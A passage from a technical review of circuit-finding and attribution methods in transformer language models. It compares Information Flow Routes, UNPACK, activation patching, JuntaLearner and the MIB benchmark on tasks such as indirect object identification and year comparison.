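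The algorithm works from the top down:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into it.
3. Keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, along with the nodes they come from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of those nodes until the graph reaches the input tokens.

The threshold compares an edge only with the other edges into the same node. Ferrando and Voita drew the graph for "Mary" with $\tau=0.04$. At that value, a chain of three edges with an importance of 0.05 each would stay in the graph, although the chain carries only 0.0125% of the final vector. The graph therefore shows what mattered locally at each step. It also favors MLP blocks, because each block counts as a single edge while attention is split among many heads and positions. Ferrando and Voita say separate thresholds could correct for this, but they did not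 try them.

### What a contrast prompt changes

To compare their routes with circuits found by patching, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head in GPT-2 small appeared in the routes for a given task. On the names task, the routes consisted largely of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but also included several heads outside it that appeared on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then extracted routes for prompts with three different names and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other, which removed these generic heads.

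The previous-token heads also dropped out, although they belong to the patched circuit. Ferrando and Voita count this in their method's favor, since it shows that these heads are important on both kinds of prompt. But a head can appear equally often on two prompts and write different information on each. At "went", a previous-token head records that the previous word was "John", which is useful only if "John" comes up again. Patching replaces what the head wrote on one prompt with what it wrote on the other, so it can detect a difference that counting how often the head appears would miss.

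The disagreement is sharper for the year-span task that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had studied this task with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks raise the scores of later years. The circuit kept 89.5% of the model's preference for valid years over invalid ones when the rest of the model processed contrast prompts, in which the start year ended in 01. With these prompts, a component that normally promotes years after 32 would promote years after 01 instead, which makes its contribution easy to notice.

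Ferrando and Voita also extracted routes for the contrast prompts. When the start year ended in 01, the model used nearly the same heads as on the original prompts, presumably because it still had to predict a later year. When the start year ended in 00, the heads from the patched circuit became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile and its results are subjective, because they depend on which contrast a person chooses.

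This experiment is weaker evidence against patching than it looks. Ferrando and Voita compared their routes on the two kinds of prompt but did not repeat the patching with 00. Patching with 01 can still find the right heads even if they are active on both prompts, because the heads carry information about a different year in each. A year ending in 00 also changes the tokenization as well as the comparison. GPT-2 splits "1732" into the tokens "17" and "32" but keeps "1700" as a single token, which is why Hanna and colleagues left such years out. The heads in their circuit attend to the two-digit token, which a prompt with "1700" doesn't have. Some of the change that Ferrando and Voita saw may come from this difference in tokenization.

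People who use patching agree that the result depends on the contrast, but they regard the contrast as part of the question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts that represent the language. The paper gives a similar list for the names task, which the table adapts to the sentence about Mary and John.

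| Names in the contrast prompt | Right answer | What patching locates |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | The name and position of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | The name of the answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | What depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the parts relevant to the task |

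In the original prompt the answer is Mary, the first name, so the second row changes the name but not the position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the general point that the contrast prompt "essentially defines the task". It cites Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), whose *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* makes the same argument about testing a finished circuit. What a circuit has to do in a test depends on what replaces the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

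"Subjective" therefore seems too strong, provided that researchers say which contrast they used and claim no more than it can show. It is harder to answer the practical objection that needing a contrast limits patching to a few sentence templates. Ferrando and Voita add that patching can activate backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A method that changes nothing inside the model avoids this problem.

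### Mapping ordinary text in Llama 2

Because their method doesn't need templated prompts, Ferrando and Voita could measure the importance of every attention head and MLP block in Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. They wanted to know which parts the model uses in general, which can't be learned by patching on a single task.

Previous-token heads, defined as those that take more than half of their input from the preceding token at least 70% of the time, were almost always by far the most important heads in their layers. In the lower layers, subword-merging heads were also among the most important. These heads combine the pieces of a word split into several tokens, and they matter little at the first piece. Both kinds of heads were already known from translation models.

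Ferrando and Voita found that the pattern of important components depended more on the current token than on the next one. They could infer the part of speech of function words, such as prepositions, fairly accurately from the pattern alone, but nouns, verbs and other content words were much harder to tell apart.

Unusually, heads and MLP blocks contributed almost nothing to the vector at the first period in a text, except in the first and last few layers. Later tokens attended to this period as they would to the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Nobody had to suspect this behaviour beforehand to find it, which is a good argument for a method that can run on any text.

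Some heads specialized in a type of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, and they differed from the heads for code and for languages other than English. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one of the two. To check what the specialized heads do, Ferrando and Voita used their output-value matrices to list the tokens each head promotes most strongly. One code head promoted words such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone", and heads for other languages promoted tokens from several languages while avoiding English. This evidence comes from the weights, so it is independent of the importance scores. But Ferrando and Voita did not switch any of these heads off, so it is unclear how much the model's answers depend on them.

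### The same map for every answer

The method starts from the final vector and compares every edge with the sum it feeds. It doesn't use the score of any particular next word, so on the names task it produces the same map for "Mary" and "John". That map can't show that one word in the prompt supported "Mary" while another opposed it.

Chen and colleagues, whose own method appears below, measured this in GPT-2 small. They used prompts with three different names and compared how much credit the third name received for predicting itself and for predicting one of the other two. AttnLRP, which traces relevance backward from a chosen score, gave the third name 54.5% of the positive credit for predicting itself and −4.3% for predicting the other name. Information Flow Routes gave it 7.2% in both cases.

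Even so, the method ranks input tokens well. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Information Flow Routes with AttnLRP on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems, using the model Qwen3-8B. The test masks the highest-ranked tokens of the prompt first and measures how fast the model's own response becomes less probable. The probability fell faster with rankings from Information Flow Routes on all 13 sets, though by very little on two. This test measures only the effect on the response the model actually gave. The final vectors mostly serve to produce that response, which may be why a map that ignores the chosen word does so well.

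Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to explain, because the text they generate takes in information from the prompt and the answer then draws on that text. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Information Flow Routes misses this indirect influence because it measures only direct contributions from the input to the answer. In one example, a police officer's cap in a photograph was important evidence, and the model's reasoning mentioned it. Ranking by direct contributions put the cap 164th out of 176 image patches, while adding up all the paths through the generated words put it second. Yuan and colleagues also found that Information Flow Routes ranks text too highly compared with images. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, the ten top-ranked tokens were all text, many of them option letters and punctuation.

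Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. It addresses the first problem by also tracing credit back through the generated tokens, and they found that even one such extra step improves the results. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, FlashTrace beat Information Flow Routes on 12 of the 13 sets, usually by a small margin.

### Treating every component as a lookup

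UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, also needs only a single forward pass, but it starts from the score of a chosen word. It treats an MLP block as the same kind of lookup that an attention head performs, with each neuron's input vector as a key, its activation as the strength of the match, and its output vector as a value. Both compute

$$\sum_i \phi(S)_i\,U_i$$

where $S_i$ is how well entry $i$ matches, $\phi$ turns the matches into weights, and $U_i$ is the entry's value. The entries are positions for a head and neurons for an MLP block.

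UNPACK first measures how much each component adds directly to the chosen score, which gives the component its initial credit $I$. It then divides that credit in two stages.

The first stage divides it among the component's entries, according to how much each one contributed in the direction $d$ that the credit concerns:

$$I_i=I\,\frac{r_i}{D},\qquad r_i=\phi(S)_i\,\langle U_i,d\rangle,\qquad D=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k r_k\Big|,\;0.8\sum_k|r_k|\Big)$$

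At the top of the model, $d$ is the direction that raises the chosen word's score. Further down, it is the output the attention or MLP block wrote.

The sum that the proximity formula handled badly shows the difference. Suppose a block's two entries contribute $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, so it writes $(2,1)$. Their dot products with the output are 6 and −1, which add up to 5. Their absolute values add up to 7, and 80% of that is 5.6. This is larger than 5, so it becomes the divisor, and the entries get 1.07 and −0.18 of the credit. The negative sign still shows that the second entry opposes the output.

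In a test on 15 short prompts, the token rankings were no better than chance without the 80% floor. But the floor loses some credit, so the two shares in the example add up to only 0.89. When contributions nearly cancel, as 10 and −9.9 do, the floor removes more than 99% of the credit. UNPACK therefore conserves credit only approximately, and least well where parts of the model offset each other.

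In the second stage, each entry passes its share to the earlier components that built it. For a neuron, these are the components whose outputs fed its activation. For a position that a head looked at, UNPACK splits the share into thirds:

- The query branch goes to components that wrote at the head's own position and so influenced what it was looking for.
- The key branch goes to components that wrote at the position it looked at and made that position match.
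- The value branch goes to components that supplied what the head copied from there.

Suppose a name mover head gets a credit of 0.9 for copying "Mary". The query branch passes 0.3 of it back to the word "to", where the S-inhibition heads wrote which name to avoid. The key and value branches each pass 0.3 back to the position of "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore get credit for steering the name mover. Information Flow Routes holds attention weights constant, so these heads can appear in its graph only by supplying enough of the vector at "to".

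The two stages repeat until the credit reaches the input tokens. To find out what feeds a particular component, researchers can start from that component instead of the output.

### How UNPACK compares with interventions

In the first of three tests of the method, Chen and colleagues examined connection strength in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each component by how strongly its output influences the matches in later heads or MLP blocks. They then removed that output from what either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks read, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlations between the scores and this decline were 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks.

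These are high correlations for a method that doesn't intervene, but the test was fairly easy. Chen and colleagues picked five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, and components that differ a lot are easier to rank. Both quantities also tend to be larger for a component that writes a larger vector. The test uses scores from before the two-stage division, so it doesn't measure how well UNPACK divides credit.

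The second test did involve the division. On 100 prompts from the names task, Chen and colleagues started from heads in the known circuit and checked upstream for the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had found there. The table shows how often a member of the expected group appeared in the right branch, and the median rank of that group's highest-ranked member among all earlier heads.

| Connection | Branch | Found | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
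|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name movers | Query | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 98% | 3 | 7 |

S-inhibition heads always appeared among the sources of the name movers' queries, but among the sources of their keys only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This difference between branches agrees with the path-patching results, and a method that gives each head a single score could not have shown it. The test is lenient in that one well-placed head is enough for a whole group to count as found.

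Results for the year-span circuit were more mixed. Once Chen and colleagues excluded layer 0, UNPACK placed a member of each expected group in the top four, but some members ranked much lower. Of the six heads that Hanna and colleagues named as inputs to one MLP block, the best ranked second and the worst 31st.

The third test was the token-removal test in which UNPACK did better than AttnLRP. The table gives the area between the two probability curves for each method and the share of the 300 sentences in which the area was positive.

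| Method | Area | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP (relevance with constant attention weights) | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The gap between the first two methods is too small to mean much. Asking about a particular word makes UNPACK more informative, but it didn't noticeably improve the ranking here. The relevance methods' scores depend on the logit they start from. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and if AttnLRP starts from one of these, its shares must add up to a negative total, which reverses the map. AttnLRP then ranked the tokens in the right order in only 6% of cases. Chen and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average logit before applying any of the methods.

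### The credit that layer 0 always receives

The last column of the ranking table is worse than the one before it because heads in layer 0 receive a large share of the credit. On the names task, five layer 0 heads together received about 55% of the credit flowing into the name movers, while the strongest S-inhibition head received 1.5%. A reader who judged by the amount of credit would conclude that the name movers depend mostly on layer 0.

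To find out what this credit means, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on prompts with three different names. In layers 2 to 6, components from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources of the heads they had fed. For example, duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. The results for the layer-0 heads hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a bias term, a constant that a network adds regardless of input.

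The credit given to the layer-0 heads is justified because later components read their output, but they read it on any prompt. Separating such constant contributions from task-specific ones requires a contrast prompt, which flow mapping was supposed to make unnecessary.

A contrast prompt doesn't separate them perfectly either. Wang and colleagues found by patching that head 0.1 helps detect the repeated name, but in UNPACK's comparison it looks like a constant. Its share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads even rose from 11% to 15% when no name was repeated. Like the previous-token heads in Information Flow Routes, it may be active on both kinds of prompt but write something that matters on only one.

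Chen and colleagues could not make the comparison for the year-span task because they had no matching prompt without the task. With layer 0 included, the best members of the groups that patching had identified mostly ranked around tenth, and they could not tell from UNPACK alone which of the higher-ranked components were specific to comparing years.

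## Whether a large contribution means a causal role

Flow maps measure a component's contribution, which is what it supplied in the actual run. Patching measures its causal effect, which is how much the output would change if the component did something else, usually what it does on the contrast prompt. The two measures differ for a head that does the same thing on both prompts, as the layer-0 heads in UNPACK's maps seem to. They can also differ for components that do change, because of how later layers combine their outputs.

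### A model with two heads

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. Each outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and together they give the right answer a score of 4. The table shows three ways later layers might turn their outputs, $a$ and $b$, into that score. We remove a head by replacing its output with 0, its value on the contrast prompt.

| What the model needs | Score | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
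|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | $4\min(a+b,\,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both heads | $4ab$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The sum of the heads | $2a+2b$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns each head a relevance of 2 in every row, because it splits a sum in proportion to its terms and a product equally between its two factors. The flow map is therefore the same whether removing head A would reduce the score to zero, halve it or leave it unchanged.

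Patching one head at a time does not solve the problem, because the single effects add up to the joint effect only when the model sums the heads' outputs. If either head is enough, patching each one alone has zero effect, although together they supplied the entire answer. If the model needs both, the single effects add up to 8, twice the loss from removing both heads.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly what the single effects leave out. Let $E(C)$ be the drop in the score when every component in the set $C$ is patched. Then

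$$E(C)=\sum_{M\in C}E(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\ge 2}I(T)$$

where $I(T)$ is the interaction among the members of $T$ that no smaller group accounts for. For heads A and B, the interaction is 4 if either is enough, −4 if the model needs both, and 0 if it sums them. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, far too many to measure one by one.

Interactions between heads are large in GPT-2 small. On the names task, patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, so whether those heads help the model depends on whether the circuit is intact.

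### Removing a component and restoring it

A researcher can also run the model on the contrast prompt and set one component to the value it had on the original prompt. In the two-head model, restoring head A alone brings back the whole score if either head is enough, none of it if both are required, and half of it if the model adds their outputs.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates. The researchers, a different group from the developers of UNPACK, search for a circuit once by removing connections and once by restoring them, keeping about the same number each time. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the removal search finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoration search does, and to an ADDER gate if both do. If one search kept many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections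 would get the wrong label.

They checked the labels on the names task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing a second connection did little further damage. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two was much worse than removing one.

The smallest faithful circuit includes every input to each AND and ADDER gate but only one input to each OR gate, so a faithful circuit can leave out backups. Disabling the behaviour requires removing every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Gradient estimates such as EAP miss OR gates entirely, because the slope for one input is zero while the other is still working. ACDC can find part of an OR gate, since removing one input makes the other necessary.

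Real heads fit these categories only roughly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, much as in an OR gate. This head ranked 12th in the model by removal and first by restoration. But only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by restoration, whereas all nine did by removal.

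The negative name movers don't fit any of the three gates. They lower the correct name's score, and patching S-inhibition head 8.6 halves this effect. An AND gate doesn't describe this dependence, because its components must work together to help with the answer.

For any component, the gap between the two measurements is

$$E_{\text{remove}}-E_{\text{restore}}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

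Here $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output differs between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the remaining computation. The gap is zero if either difference is zero or if the rest of the computation is linear. Removal and restoration should therefore agree when the prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the removal and restoration rankings was 0.51 when the contrast prompts had three unrelated names and 0.92 when they swapped the two names. But the swap also moves all four induction heads out of the top 26 by removal, so the removal ranking agrees better with restoration but misses part of the circuit.

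The compiled transformers that researchers use to check circuit-finding methods hardly test for this problem. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the gap was essentially zero for every component.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Both heads in the two-head model are active, but a backup head may do nothing until another head fails. Suppose head A writes 4, and head B, in a later layer, writes 4 only if A has written nothing. On the original prompt, A contributes 4 and B contributes 0, yet removing either one leaves the total at 4. Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A flow map correctly attributes the output to A, while patching one head at a time shows no effect for either head.

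Language models often compensate in this way, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's top choice, so some of the recovery may come from these blocks lowering it less. The compensation surprised them because it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backup components.

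*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 1 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect.

The heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups are a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers and measured these heads again. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as we would expect from a backup, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer to helping it. But of the four heads that behave most like name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they look more like additional name movers than backups.

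### Holding the backups still

Suzy's throw makes a difference again if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to transformers in *Slaying the Hydra*. While patching a component, they hold some later components at their values on the original prompt so that these can't compensate. They call the held components witnesses.

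On the names task, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. Patching with witnesses gave the primaries 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups may have scored higher under ordinary patching because the contrast prompts in these experiments changed only the repeated name. The June paper used contrast prompts with three unrelated names, and its ranking by removal placed the four backups that most resemble name movers between 15th and 128th.

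Pinning every later head also changes what the experiment measures, since it is then path patching to the logits. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way, so it is not surprising that pinning returns these heads to the top of the ranking. Pinning brings the measured effect closer to the head's contribution, because it removes most of the ways the rest of the model could respond.

Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. Let $E(M;W)$ be the drop in the logit difference when the set $M$ is patched and the set $W$ is pinned, while everything else recomputes. The witness-integrated set effect, or WISE, is then

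$$\text{WISE}=\mathbb{E}_{(M,W)\sim p}\big[E(M;W)\big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the sets are drawn. There is also a version for restoration. Patching whole sets helps even without pinning, because a primary component and its backup sometimes land in the same set, which reveals their joint effect.

Trying every set is impossible, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets have large effects:

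1. Give every attention head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and patch the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Do this for several sets.
3. For each set, pin a chosen fraction of the later heads, which can be none or all of them.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to favor sets that make it fall further.
5. Repeat while reducing $k$ in stages. On Llama 3.1 8B, $k$ goes from 142 down to 7.

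Choosing the top $k$ heads has no useful gradient, so the algorithm computes the gradient as if each head were partly selected. It ranks the heads by the gradients it recorded during training, because training with Adam makes their final scores a poor measure of effect size.

Matryoshka Attribution looks for parts that preserve a behaviour when everything else is patched, whereas JuntaLearner usually looks for parts that destroy it when patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two, along with older methods, on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used five tasks: the names task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated series of words, and remembering which box holds an object.

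The table shows average scores over the 15 combinations of model and task, weighted toward small circuits. "Lost" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is patched, and "kept" is the share that remains when everything else is patched. "Specific" is the loss on the task minus the average loss on the model's other tasks.

| Method | Lost | Kept | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
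| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner barely improved on patching heads one at a time, the method whose flaws it was meant to correct, when it used one setting per model. Its lead is larger in the top row because that row uses its highest-scoring settings for each task and measure, an advantage the other methods did not have. It did better on Llama, where a single setting beat EAP, EAP-IG and Matryoshka Attribution on all three measures.

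The improvement came from patching sets, not from pinning. The researchers estimate that shrinking the sets in stages gave better scores on all three models than training on single heads throughout. But none of the single settings in the table uses witnesses, and pinning all the later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, pinning made the circuits more specific to their tasks but lowered the other two scores. One likely reason is that backup heads can take over in the tests themselves, so a head that supplied the answer gets little credit if another head can replace it.

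### What a list of shares can reveal

Both approaches divide scores into shares, and a theorem limits what anyone can learn from the shares alone. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that assign each input a share of a model's output. They asked whether someone who sees only the shares can tell how the output responds to small changes in one input, for example whether raising the input raises the output.

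The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs or a single one, such as all zeros:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's share depends only on its own function.

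There are also two assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values in question, as an all-zeros baseline normally does. The possible models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

Under these conditions, any test that relies only on the shares satisfies

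$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the test is meant to distinguish models whose output falls as the input rises from models whose output rises with it. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of correctly identifying a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly identifying a rising one. If sensitivity is at least 80%, specificity is at most 20%. Guessing "falling" 80% of the time, without looking at the shares, would do equally well.

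Two models with a single input $x$ show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current input be 2. One model outputs $x$ everywhere. The other's output rises linearly from 0 to 2.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.5, and then equals $4-x$. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the current input, so any complete method gives the input a share of 2 in both. Yet near 2, increasing the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because we can add up one such function for each input.

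The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't prove that a method fails on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with small networks on eight datasets. They tested integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Both methods are complete and linear, and both performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no better on images.

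The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. They do predict the response to a small enough change. EAP-IG may also fall outside the theorem, because it scores internal connections and is not strictly an integrated gradient.

The theorem does not cover the main flow methods either. It assumes that shares depend only on the function a model computes, but layer-wise relevance propagation can give different shares to two networks that compute the same function. Its shares also add up to the output itself, not to a difference from a baseline. Information Flow Routes does not divide the score, and UNPACK can lose part of the credit. But being outside the theorem does not make these methods reliable guides to causal effects. In the two-head model, relevance propagation gave identical shares in three cases where removing a head had three different results.

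Researchers can run the model on changed inputs to learn directly what they can't infer from the shares. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels, if its output can't change too steeply. The test would produce no false positives and detect a response more than 90% of the time. They therefore recommend defining the task precisely and looking for a method that optimizes for it directly.

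Arora and colleagues point out that Matryoshka Attribution's training measures how the model behaves with parts patched. Its scores only rank the parts, so they don't have to satisfy completeness. But a method that optimizes one task may do poorly on another. Matryoshka Attribution nearly matched JuntaLearner at finding parts that preserve a behaviour, but was clearly worse at finding parts whose removal destroys it.

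### What each side concedes

Chen and colleagues, who developed UNPACK, accept that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary, and describe their method as a complement to intervention. They leave open whether contributions can predict the effects of interventions in general.

Researchers who intervene on single components concede that the effects they measure don't reflect those components alone. In their June paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote that only a full search over combinations, which is impractical in current models, is guaranteed to control for interactions. They suggest measuring interactions to learn about the model, since a large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. In October, they added that the components that can sustain a behaviour may not be the ones whose removal disables it. Explaining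 an answer may therefore require a different circuit from preventing it.

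## How the methods score on shared tests

A shared test for circuits must target either the parts that can sustain a behaviour or the parts whose removal disables it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) targets the first. In its circuit-localization track, researchers submit a score for each of a model's components or connections. The benchmark turns these scores into circuits, patches everything outside each circuit, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

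The track has four tasks. Researchers had already closely studied two of them, the names task and arithmetic (addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits). Mueller and colleagues added two less familiar ones so that methods would not be tuned to the same few examples. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other consists of grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, split into easy and hard sets. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the color questions correctly, so there is no behaviour to explain on that task.

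Every prompt has a fixed contrast prompt, which replaces the second "John" with a third name on the names task, changes the numbers on the arithmetic task, and changes the order or labels of the options on the multiple-choice tasks. Researchers develop their methods on public data, but the official leaderboard uses a hidden test set. The hidden prompts for the names task contain people and objects that never appear in the public ones. This makes it harder to tune a method to particular prompts, but researchers can still tune it to the score.

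MIB's other track tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a given concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. SAE features did no better there than the plain coordinates of the model's vectors.

### Two areas on one graph

Most earlier tests gave the faithfulness of a single circuit, which depended on the researchers' choice of cutoff. MIB tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. As before, it is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully patched model and 1 if it matches the intact one. The two summary scores are

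$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. The benchmark estimates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

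The table works through two invented rankings of a model's connections, using five sizes instead of ten.

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ranking A | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| Faithfulness, ranking B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

For ranking A, the four strips under the curve have areas of 0.03, 0.08, 0.36 and 0.60, which add up to 1.07. Ranking A has the better CPR because its larger circuits outperform the model. Ranking B has the better CMD because it recovers most of the behaviour with 10% of the connections and its circuits never outperform the model.

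A circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out parts that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues consider CPR suited to finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD suited to finding the whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance. When building circuits, they keep the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

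### The first ranking and the 2025 shared task

The next table averages the public test scores that Mueller and colleagues reported for 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.62 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 1.32 | 0.09 |
| EAP | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Random ordering | 0.27 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG came first on both scores, though its lead over EAP in CMD was tiny. Information Flow Routes, which measures contributions without a contrast prompt, did only somewhat better than chance, and its results varied widely. On arithmetic in Llama it had a CPR of 0.96, well ahead of EAP's 0.56, but on the names task in the same model it did worse than a random ordering.

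Exact patching of one connection at a time was so slow that Mueller and colleagues could run it on only three combinations. It was the best method for the names task in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.28. In Qwen, however, it did worse than EAP-IG on the same task, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it used fewer prompts, and that the effect of patching each connection alone doesn't reliably predict the effect of patching thousands together.

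A 2025 workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a shared task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues entered combinations of existing methods (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). They first used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which refines the choice of connections by training. Edge pruning doesn't record whether a connection helps or hurts, so they had to restore the signs afterward. They then averaged the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG.

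On the hidden test set, this combination raised the average CPR over three model and task pairs from EAP-IG's 1.59 to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Most of the gain came from GPT-2 small. Averaging the three EAP methods without edge pruning gave no overall gain, because it helped on the names task but hurt on the color questions. The MIB paper's hidden-test scores for EAP-IG on the same three pairs average 1.71 rather than 1.59, a difference half as large as the improvement. Mondorf and colleagues also tried adding Information Flow Routes to the mixture, but left it out because it was clearly weaker.

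### Relevance methods beside gradients and learned masks

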